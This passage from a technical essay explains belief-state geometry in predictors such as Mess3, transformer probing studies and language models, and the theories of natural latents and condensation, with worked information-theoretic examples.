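number of states needed ≲ (1/d)^dim₀

coding cost in bits ≲ dim₁ · log₂(1/d)

The average number of bits needed to encode the remembered box is its entropy. The exponent for this entropy, the information dimension dim₁, reflects that the belief visits some boxes more often than others, and it never exceeds dim₀.

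For a version of Mess3 with more frequent moves and less reliable letters, Marzen and Crutchfield estimate that dim₀ is about 1.8. If the bound is met, cutting distortion tenfold takes about 63 (10^1.8) times as many states, but only about 6 more bits to specify one of them. Cutting it a millionfold takes about 63 billion times as many states and 36 more bits.

A predictor that gives every state its own symbol, with separate entries for its forecasts and for what follows it, needs more memory than one that stores the belief as two coordinates. The predictor that uses coordinates needs only about three more bits per coordinate to cut the distortion tenfold. It can compute the forecasts and updates for every point from the same three matrices, which contain 27 numbers in all, so it doesn't need a list of categories.

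Remembering only the most recent letters can be much worse. Suppose each extra letter reduces the distortion by 10%. A tenfold reduction then takes 22 more letters, which multiplies the number of possible memories by 3²², or about 31 billion, and requires up to 35 more bits. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that the benefit of each extra letter can be arbitrarily small, even for a process with few hidden states.

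Because these are upper bounds, they are better evidence that precision takes little memory than that a list of discrete states must be long. Boxes are only one way to group beliefs, and a better grouping might need fewer states. Only an exact predictor is certain to need infinitely many. The proof also has one gap, because its step from a limited stretch of the future to the whole future relies partly on a plausibility argument.

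A finite sample further limits how many states are useful. One can estimate the distortion from T observations only to within about 1/√T. If the dimension is 1.8, at most about T^0.9 states are therefore useful, or some 4,000 for 10,000 observations.

Rounding errors in a belief needn't accumulate as they do in an analog memory that holds a number. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, updates bring neighbouring beliefs closer together on average. If one predictor of Mess3 sees the first A and another misses it, their probabilities for state 1 are 0.85 and 0.33, a gap of 0.52. The gap shrinks to 0.12 if both then see an A, and to 0.28 if both see a B. New observations therefore partly correct errors, as von Neumann's restoring stages do, but without forcing the memory into separate values. They can do this only because old letters gradually stop affecting the belief, so they can't correct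 errors this way in a predictor that has to remember the first letter of a sequence forever.

### The fractal in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues looked for these beliefs in a small transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten letters. They trained it to predict the next letter of Mess3 and gave it no information about the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible sequence and, for each one, recorded the vector a at the end of the residual stream and calculated the exact belief b. They fit a linear probe, Wa + c, by regression to predict the probabilities in b rather than a yes-or-no label.

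In the 64-dimensional space, the regression found a two-dimensional plane on which the network's vectors formed nearly the same fractal as the exact beliefs. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the probabilities were typically off by 0.02 or less.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a triangle from almost anything, so Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, which gave a similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fractal disappeared and all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

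But Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network stores more than its forecast of the next letter. Each letter's probability is a fixed multiple of a hidden state's probability plus a constant, so if a linear probe can recover the forecasts, one can also recover the beliefs about the hidden states.

Shai and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network on the Random-Random-XOR process, or RRXOR. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. The next bit is a fair coin toss both at the start of a group and after its first bit, but these two situations have different futures. After the first bit, the next two bits complete the group, so one determines the other, while at the start of a group the next two bits are independent.

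An optimal predictor of RRXOR has 36 possible belief states, but most occur only before it has identified where the groups begin. After that, it needs only five: the start of a group, a first bit of 0, a first bit of 1, a pair of bits that match, and a pair that differ. Their statistical complexity is 2.25 bits. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't always require a continuum of states, since five discrete symbols are enough for RRXOR in the long run.

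The network's representation of the 36 beliefs was spread across its layers, and the regression found the whole pattern only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all of them. They then measured the distances between pairs of beliefs in this representation. Distances between the exact beliefs accounted for these with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, while distances between the next-bit forecasts gave an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore distinguished between pasts that gave the same next-bit forecast but different later forecasts. The final layer can discard these distinctions because its output concerns only the next bit.

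The evidence from RRXOR also has weaknesses. Joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs to fit with, and the tests with held-out and shuffled data were run on Mess3, not RRXOR. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require beliefs to be easy to read. A transformer can also look back at earlier letters through attention, so in principle it can recompute a belief instead of carrying it forward. The theorem about causal states applies most directly to recurrent networks, which have only their internal state to predict from.

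### How networks arrive at their beliefs

Each belief update depends on the one before it, but attention processes all the letters in a context at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention in a one-layer transformer instead adds up a separate correction for each letter. The weight of a letter shrinks with each step into the past by a constant factor, 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of a move to each of the other hidden states.

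Such a sum can't be exact. In the version of Mess3 above, where the factor is 0.85, two As in a row would raise the "probability" of state 1 to 1.29, while the exact belief is 0.975. Consistent with this, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal after the attention step. The vectors matched the exact beliefs only after the next part of the layer, which processes each position separately. The network therefore ends up with almost the same memory as the ideal predictor but computes it differently.

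Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs. Networks with random weights fitted it poorly. They also tested a four-symbol process called the Bloch Walk, which no model with a finite number of hidden states can generate. Yet a belief about the process can be described with only two numbers, the coordinates of a point in a disc. The mathematics comes from the theory of a single quantum bit, although neither the data nor the networks are quantum.

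Both transformers and LSTMs learned the disc. The similarities between pairs of beliefs in the networks matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for beliefs based on only the last three symbols. This goes further than Mess3, where you can still describe the network as holding three discrete concepts with varying confidence, because the two numbers for the Bloch Walk don't represent confidence in any finite list of possibilities. Riechers and colleagues found a similar result for a process that even a finite quantum system can't generate.

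Studies have reached different conclusions about the architectures. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that transformers and Mamba, a newer design that updates a running state, can track the hidden state of a Markov model, but LSTMs can't. The two studies used different tasks and standards of success, which may explain the disagreement. The vectors in Mamba formed five separate clusters, one for each hidden state. A network whose beliefs are usually close to certainty would also produce such clusters, so they don't prove that Mamba stores only five values.

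### Language models

Networks trained on a single artificial process might behave differently from language models, which are trained on varied text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models' training data is unlikely to have included them. The language models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

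For two of the three new families of processes, the probes did better than next-letter probabilities alone would allow. Results for the third were mixed. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the vectors for the last ten letters with a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the forecasts moved towards those that fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce the same forecasts. But a belief includes the information needed for the next forecast, and that information alone might have caused the change.

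High R² values need careful interpretation here, because even strings without long-range structure gave surprisingly high values for most of the processes. The language models also forecast less well than the probes suggest. The largest model's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that knows the process but remembers only the last three to five letters. The layers seem to contain information that the model does not fully use in its forecasts.

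*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for short memories. They compared 12 language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched the language models throughout. They also trained a one-layer transformer on one process with three hidden states. Its weights closely matched those of a simple predictor that adds up contributions from the last eight symbols. This sum resembles the fading sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found in the attention step. When older symbols quickly stop affecting the prediction, such a sum can predict almost as well as an exact belief about the hidden state, so accurate forecasts alone are not evidence that a network tracks that belief.

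Ordinary text is harder to use as a test, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's vectors along one of eight directions. At each token the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95, and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-weight transformer on the text and compared it with an ideal observer that was given the ring and the language model's probabilities.

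The transformer only partly tracked the variable. A probe on its best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and the probe's most probable state was correct 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could jump from any direction to any other, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. So most of the 0.49 probably comes from recognising the kind of text each direction produces, and only a small part from having learned how the directions follow one another. The first transformer's advantage disappeared before the first change of direction in each document, where having learned the ring cannot help.

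An exact belief about everything that shapes a text would also be too large to store. Shai and colleagues note that even an exact belief about a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model therefore has to compress its beliefs. For example, it could track several hidden processes separately, or place related values along a curve, as *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes for estimates of an average.

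## Natural latents: when two predictors must share a concept

Two predictors can make the same forecasts with different latent variables, the hidden quantities in a model that explain the observed data. For example, they may use different hidden states for Mess3. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one predictor's latent variable is nevertheless guaranteed to be a function of any other predictor's.

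The natural latents argument starts with two predictors, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with one latent variable, while Bob may use a completely different one. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, contains enough information to work out hers.

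### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable M *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once one knows M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M)

If M is an exact mediator, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once M is known. The mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|M), is the information that the two parts still share given M, so it is zero in this case.

A variable R is *redundant* if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any patch reveals it. The redundancy errors are H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

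A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a small error ε. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because any region containing many molecules gives nearly the same estimate of it. It also mediates because the molecules move chaotically, so once one knows the temperature, the details of one region hardly help to predict those of a distant one.

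### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose M mediates exactly and R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. R is therefore constant for each value of M, which means M determines R.

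When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is effectively whether heads or tails was in the majority, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. If each redundancy error is taken to be 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. One of those errors is actually zero, so the bound can be halved to 0.058 bits.

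The majority is not a natural latent here. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them. It doesn't distinguish a coin that came up heads 510 times from one that came up heads 900 times, even though their next batches will look very different.

### The only guaranteed translation

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, because hers is redundant and his mediates. The second theorem is that no other mediator gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

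The theorem assumes that Alice's variable mediates. As a commenter points out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, without that assumption she could use a constant, which is a function of everything but explains nothing.

If Alice and Bob both have exact natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information. The natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to find concepts that survive a change of theory. A natural latent in an old theory will be a function of the latent variables in any new theory that makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains their connection.

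However, the same information can take many forms. Alice might store a temperature in degrees while Bob stores a scrambled version of its digits. And if X₁ and X₂ share several facts, their natural latent is all of those facts together. For example, if two strings of 200 random bits have the same first 100 bits and the rest are independent, the natural latent is the whole block of 100 shared bits. The theorem gives no reason to store those bits separately, so it doesn't establish separability. Eisenstat's theory of condensation, of which natural latents are a special case, divides shared information into smaller pieces.

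The theorem does not require discrete values either, since temperature and the bias of a coin are both continuous. The two predictors must share information that is useful in many places, such as any region of the gas or any later batch of flips. This wide usefulness is the part of reusability that matters for prediction. The predictors don't have to store the information in the same form each time they use it.

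Other natural latents take discrete values. Wentworth and Lorell's third case is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, in which part of the state changes slowly and the rest mixes quickly. Suppose a bird flies to a random bush in the same garden every minute, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the road to a similar garden instead. Its present bush helps to predict its position in 100 minutes only by showing which garden it is in. The chance that it will then be in the other garden is about 1%, so its later position leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which garden it started in. The garden is therefore an approximate natural latent with two values. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes tulips and sunflowers whose heights and colours vary continuously, while the latent variable that connects these observations, species, has only two values.

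### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given the shared value. In the strings above, the constraint is that the first 100 bits match.

Most pairs of variables fail this test, including the species and flight of the garden birds described earlier. Since a sparrow may fly off or stay, f₁(sparrow) would have to equal both f₂(flies off) and f₂(stays). The same holds for a hen, so all four values are equal and the only redundant variable is a constant. But a constant explains none of the 0.53 bits that species and flight share.

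*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) calculates, for this distribution, the least information a mediator can contain about the pair while making the two variables independent given the mediator. The minimum is 0.87 bits, more than the 0.53 bits of mutual information between the variables. The mediator that achieves it is a hidden bit, and each variable is a noisy copy of that bit, wrong about 5.3% of the time.

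Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a coin toss X₁, the toss is an exact natural latent. If an unrelated toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of outcomes is possible, so no exact natural latent exists. In practice, then, the theory depends on its approximate version.

There are two ways to measure approximate redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses the *deterministic* version, H(M|X₁), which counts all the uncertainty about M that remains after seeing X₁. The *stochastic* version, I(M;X₂|X₁), counts only the part of that uncertainty that seeing X₂ would remove. The difference matters for continuous quantities, such as a coin's bias. After 1,000 flips, the bias could still be any of a continuum of values, and specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits. The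 deterministic error is therefore infinite. The stochastic error is only half a bit, because a second batch of 1,000 flips halves the variance of the estimate, which removes ½ log₂ 2 bits of uncertainty.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that this half bit remains however long the two batches are. The essay also derives the limit for two quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution and correlation ρ. If a latent variable mediates exactly between them, at least one of its stochastic redundancy errors is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) or more. For two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, that is 0.50 bits, out of the 2.8 bits that their readings share. If some mediation error is allowed, the mediation error and both redundancy errors can all be about 0.21 bits. The thermometers therefore come fairly close to having a natural latent, but they can't have an exact one.

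The error rises as the correlation approaches 1 but falls to zero when the two quantities are identical. The essay suggests that this is part of why minds use discrete schemes such as language, since copies of a symbol can match exactly and measurements of a continuous quantity can only be close. Like von Neumann's argument for restoring signals, this explanation is about how a system stores or communicates information, so the quantity itself may still be continuous.

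### Turning a continuous latent into a discrete one

The translation theorem uses the deterministic version, so it would help to know that every good stochastic latent has a deterministic counterpart. The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) includes an example in which whether a mirror fogs up and whether skin gets goosebumps both depend on the temperature. If both happen at about the same temperature, knowing the temperature makes the two observations independent, but neither observation reveals the temperature exactly. The deterministic counterpart is whether the temperature has passed that point, which has only two values. This works because the observations are also yes-or-no facts.

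*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) reports a fatal flaw in the essay's general proof. In the paper's numerical search of small distributions, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. A new proof followed in August 2026, produced with the help of AI systems and checked in the proof-checking language Lean. It covers any two variables with finitely many values and shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Later proofs have reduced this bound to 96.

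That is still too large to be useful for the coin. The stochastic errors of its bias add up to 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, while the two batches share only 3.9 bits of information. Rounding does far better. Suppose the latent records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads. The second batch then leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and about 1 bit of the shared information remains unexplained, for a total error of 1.44 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias as a deterministic natural latent only to reasonable precision. Slightly different boundaries between the tenths would work about as well, so the rounded values reflect the limits of the data, not natural categories of coin.

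### From the theorem to real predictors

Nothing so far shows that an efficient predictor will store a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition without a proof, that a system that predicts one part of the world from another through a channel of limited bandwidth will often tend to represent the natural latent, because it is the smallest mediator.

The theory of causal states makes part of this intuition precise. If X₁ is the past and X₂ the future, an optimal predictor's memory is a mediator, because once the memory is known, the past adds nothing to the forecast. The memory therefore determines anything that could be read from the past alone and also from the future alone. If the memory is only nearly optimal, the mediation error is the predictive distortion that Marzen and Crutchfield measure.

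But a predictor with little memory needs the causal state whether or not it is a natural latent, because the future depends on that state. The bird feeder's causal state, for example, takes 1 bit to store but can't be determined from the future alone. No exact natural latent connects the feeder's past and future, because any sequence can follow any other.

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need such a small memory. Together, the vectors of those tokens mediate between past and future, but mainly because they contain the text itself. This is close to the case in which Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author warns that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused about both the theory and language.

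The guarantee also depends on how closely the predictors agree. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either of them. Yet Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message and Bob's is empty, and each satisfies the conditions to within a billionth of a bit.

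Some commenters reply that concepts ought to behave this way, since one short paper can change how researchers model the brain. They also doubt that two predictors trained on similar data would differ like this. The doubt is reasonable, but the theorem needs an extra assumption to exclude such cases. The essay gives a partial remedy, a different construction of the latents under which Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. Its general bound weakens as the number of variables grows. In the later discussion, the authors add that a version based on Solomonoff induction tolerates approximate agreement.

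Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Two single flips share only 0.08 bits of information, so neither reveals much about the coin's bias, whereas batches of 1,000 flips reveal it quite precisely. Another commenter notes that the observations of typical sensors don't determine some things people care about, so those things may not be redundant under any convenient division.

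Even when every assumption holds, Bob's latent variable may determine Alice's without giving Bob a practical way to calculate it. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "determined" as having almost no remaining entropy, and entropy doesn't depend on computing time. For example, a long pseudorandom string can determine its secret key even though nobody could recover the key in a realistic amount of time. Less extremely, a network might store a yes-or-no natural latent in whether an even number of its units are on. The network would satisfy the theorem, but the latent would be neither easy to read nor separable.

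## Condensation: why cheap retrieval favours separate concepts

The shortest record of some data is often a poor one for looking things up. Suppose a weather station records whether each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Writing 0 for sunny, 10 for cloudy and 11 for rainy takes 1.5 bits a day on average, which equals the entropy, and each day has its own codeword. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the best code for single days still uses one digit for one kind and two digits for each of the others. It averages 5/3, or about 1.667, bits a day, which is more than the entropy of about 1.585 bits.

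A code can get closer to the entropy only by encoding several days together. Five days can turn out in 243 ways, and eight binary digits can label 256, so one label for all five days takes 1.6 bits a day. The label is made by counting sunny as 0, cloudy as 1 and rainy as 2, reading the five days as a number in base 3, and writing that number in binary. Five cloudy days become 01111001. If the first day is rainy instead, the label becomes 11001010, and five of the eight digits have changed. No digit encodes just one day, so looking up Wednesday's weather means reading all eight. Longer blocks bring the total saving to at most 5%, and each lookup then requires reading more digits.

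In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, the best way to arrange a record is the one that lets you answer each question, or each set of questions, by reading as little as possible. This replaces the goal of making the record short.

### Scopes and the conditioned score

The theory starts from a list of *given variables*, X₁ to Xₙ. These can be sensor readings, but the essay *Condensation* favours treating them as answers to questions someone cares about, because dividing raw experience into variables already imposes some concepts.

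The predictor stores its information in latent variables. Each latent variable Y_S has a *scope* S, the set of questions it helps to answer. In the essay's picture of an information desk, a latent variable is a notebook and its scope is the set of tags on the cover. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The reconstruction rule says that the notebooks tagged with a question must together be enough to work out its answer exactly.

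The *conditioned score* of a set of questions A is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch:

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose scopes contain S and more), summed over every S that overlaps A

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches all those with wider scopes. A notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore omit material covered in the one on differential equations. The theory also defines a *simple score*, which requires each notebook to make sense alone and is never lower than the score with conditional entropies.

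If Y_A stands for all the latents that the clerk reads and X_A for the answers, the excess over the entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

score(A) − H(X_A) = [score(A) − H(Y_A)] + H(Y_A | X_A)

The first part is information the clerk reads more than once. The second is information the clerk reads but the visitor doesn't need. Neither can be negative, so no arrangement lets the clerk read less than the entropy.

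### Three tokens and a topic

The score can favour a shared concept. In a small example, a fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. A separate coin flip for each of three tokens then picks one of two words from that topic: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. One token has an entropy of 2 bits. Two together have 3 bits, because they share the topic, and all three have 4.

The natural arrangement has one notebook for the topic, tagged with all three tokens, and one notebook for each token, recording which of the topic's two words that token is. Each notebook holds 1 bit. The table compares this arrangement with four others.

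| Bits read for a question about | Token 1 | Token 3 | Tokens 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared topic notebook | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One notebook per token | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic tagged with tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Token 1 written out in full and tagged with all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The amount a visitor reads matches the entropy for every question only when the topic has its own shared notebook. If each token has its own notebook instead, a visitor who asks about two tokens reads the topic twice. Putting everything in one notebook makes a visitor who asks about one token read 2 bits about the others.

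The table shows that one notebook per question is not always the best arrangement, although one reader in the discussion of *Condensation* suspects that it is, and another comment states that it is always perfect. It is perfect if visitors only ever ask one question at a time, or if the answers are independent. Once visitors can ask about two related things together, separate notebooks make them retrieve the same information twice, and a shared notebook becomes worthwhile.

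The last row of the table encodes the first token in full, then each later token given the tokens before it, which is close to how a language model is trained. This is perfect for questions about the beginning of the text, such as the first token or the first two, but poor for a question about token 3 alone. The pressure toward separate concepts that the theory describes comes from having to answer many different sets of questions, so it is weak for a predictor that always has the whole preceding text and only has to predict what comes next.

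The choice of questions matters just as much. If the only question were "What are all three tokens?", one notebook holding everything would be perfect, and the topic would have no separate place in it.

### When a perfect arrangement exists

A condensation is *perfect* if every possible set of questions costs exactly its entropy. Both parts of the excess must then be zero for every set, which requires two things in addition to the reconstruction rule:

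1. Any single answer in a latent's scope must be enough to determine that latent.
2. Once one knows the latents with wider scopes that contain a latent's own, the latent must be independent of all the others, except those whose scopes lie inside its own.

The tokens satisfy both. The word "dog" alone reveals that the topic is animals, and the choices of word are independent.

The first condition is very strict. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds, and the questions concern its individual flips. A single flip gives only a hint about which kind of coin it is. One can keep a 1-bit notebook for the bias, tagged with every flip, or do without it:

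| Flips asked about | Entropy | With a notebook for the bias | One notebook per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 5.69 | 10.00 |

Neither arrangement is perfect, and none could be, because every sequence of flips is possible and no information can be recovered with certainty from every flip separately. The same obstacle rules out exact natural latents for noisy data. But for ten flips, the notebook for the bias requires only 0.003 bits more than the entropy, so anyone who asks about many flips at a time reads almost nothing extra by using the concept of a biased coin.

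How often each question is asked matters only when no perfect arrangement exists, because a perfect arrangement is the best one for every set of questions. The coin has no perfect arrangement, and a predictor that is nearly always asked about one flip should leave the bias out.

The score also somewhat favours discrete values, because a coin's bias can vary continuously and a notebook can hold only a rounded value. But the best precision depends on how many flips people ask about, so the rounded values are not natural categories of coin.

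For other data, even an approximately perfect arrangement is impossible. *Condensation* attributes this to negative interaction information, where learning a third variable can make two others more dependent. Each group in the RRXOR process, for example, has two fair random bits and a third that is 1 if they differ. Any two are independent, but together they determine the third. A single bit therefore has an entropy of 1, while any two have an entropy of 2, as do all three.

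Suppose the notebooks together hold only 2 bits, the minimum needed to answer the question about all three. Any two of the answers already take 2 bits to describe, so none of that information can sit in a notebook tagged only for the third. Every notebook that isn't empty must therefore have at least two tags. Answering the three single questions separately then means reading each of these notebooks at least twice, for a total of at least 4 bits, while the entropies add up to 3. Storing more than 2 bits can shift some of the excess to the question about all three, but the excesses across all four questions still add up to at least 1 bit.

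This is an awkward limit for a theory of concepts, because parity is a simple rule that people understand easily. The concept "the third bit indicates whether the first two differ" is a fixed fact about how the answers relate. Fixed facts take up no space in the probabilistic version of the theory, so it cannot represent this one.

### Why two good arrangements agree

Eisenstat's main theorem is that if two people arrange the same answers well, their latents must match. In the exact case, the argument uses the same step as the theory of natural latents. If two variables are independent given a third, the third determines anything that can be read from each of them separately.

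Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect arrangement for the three tokens, and Bob has a notebook Z tagged with all three. Because Bob's arrangement is perfect, each token alone determines Z. Alice can work out token 1 from her notebooks tagged 1, and token 2 from her notebooks tagged 2, so each of these collections determines Z. Since the two collections are independent given the notebooks they share, those shared notebooks, tagged with both 1 and 2, must determine Z. Repeating the step with token 3 shows that Alice's notebooks with all three tags determine Z, so they contain everything Bob wrote in it.

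In general, when both arrangements are perfect, then for any scope S, Alice's latents whose scopes include all of S determine Bob's latents whose scopes include all of S, and the reverse. The comparison has to include the wider scopes. For example, Alice's notebook for token 2 might hold a 0 for cat or hammer and a 1 for dog or saw, while Bob's might hold a 0 for cat or saw and a 1 for dog or hammer. Both arrangements are perfect, but neither of these notebooks alone gives any information about the other. Once the topic is known, each determines the other.

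For imperfect arrangements, the errors add up as they do for natural latents. If no set of questions costs either person more than δ bits above its entropy, then for a scope with k questions,

H(Bob's latent | Alice's latents at that scope and wider) ≤ (2k − 1) · δ

With three tokens and an excess of at most 0.01 bits, Alice's notebooks leave at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about Bob's topic.

The bound is useless for a coin with a thousand flips, since k is large and a single flip reveals little. Eisenstat's general theorem allows us to compare groups of flips instead. Either of two separate groups of ten flips determines the bias to within 0.003 bits. Alice's latents that bear on both groups must therefore determine Bob's bias to within about 0.006 bits, plus any failure of independence among her own latents. The drawback is that some of these latents may have a narrower scope than Bob's,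 so a latent matches a small neighbourhood of latents.

Eisenstat has since proposed a set of conditions, called *almost perfect condensation*, under which this works well:

- The arrangement has a limited number of latents.
- Any group of more than r answers in a latent's scope determines it, to within a small error.
- The independence conditions hold to within a small error.

An arrangement can also be *well separated*, meaning that of any two scopes, at least one contains more than r questions that the other lacks, leaving aside latents that concern only one question. If both arrangements are almost perfect and well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is well separated, each of its latents should correspond to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent is still determined by a small set of latents in the other arrangement. Eisenstat has described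 these consequences informally, and a full statement with proofs is still to come.

Eisenstat's main illustration of almost perfect condensation uses biased dice drawn from a bag. Each observation is the sum of two dice, each rolled once, and each die is used in many observations. A die's bias can be inferred only from many sums together, so the example shows that the theory can recover hidden causes even when every observation combines more than one of them. Eisenstat considers the example rather artificial and would like better ones.

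According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat doubts that there is a universally correct way to divide up the world, and is more interested in what different minds have in common. The mathematics nevertheless shows that, for a given set of questions, a perfect arrangement is unique if one exists, apart from differences in how people write it down. But Alice and Bob must start with the same questions, and the theory does not include a procedure for finding a good arrangement.

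### Natural latents as a special case

Wentworth and Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to establish when one predictor's latent must be a function of another's. The theory covers the case with a single shared notebook. Given a natural latent for some variables, one can put it in a notebook tagged with all of them, give each variable its own notebook, and leave all other notebooks empty. The excess for any set of questions is then at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error, so a good natural latent always yields a good condensation.

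The reverse holds only in part. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 always have the same colour, red or blue with equal odds, while token 1 is always black. A natural latent would have to include the colour as well as the topic to make tokens 2 and 3 independent. But token 1 doesn't reveal the colour, so the three tokens have no exact natural latent. Condensation can still store the topic in a notebook tagged 1, 2 and 3, and the colour in one tagged 2 and 3. Together, the two notebooks form a weaker kind of natural latent, which one can recover from any two of the three tokens but not from token 1 alone.

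The theory favours separate notebooks for facts that are needed to answer different sets of questions. In the example, if the colour went into the same notebook as the topic, anyone asking about token 1 would have to read 3 bits instead of 2.

If all three tokens had the same colour, topic and colour would have the same scope, and the theory would treat them as one latent with four values. The score would not favour recording them separately. It would even allow a notebook whose first digit records the topic and whose second records whether topic and colour "agree" under some arbitrary pairing. Separating the two facts requires finer questions, such as what colour token 2 is, regardless of the word. Finer and more varied questions produce finer concepts, which is plausible for people but makes the concepts depend largely on which questions are chosen.

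### Whole bits and free thinking

The probabilistic version measures a notebook's size by its entropy, which need not be a whole number of bits. In the weather example, a day on its own counts as 1.585 bits, although no binary code for single days has an average length that short. The algorithmic version uses actual strings and programs instead of random variables, so its lengths are always whole numbers of bits.

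*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of condensation. A main program can look up items in a list of strings, and together they must print all the observations, each labelled with its position. To score a subset of the observations, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still prints that subset correctly, then adds up the lengths of what is left.

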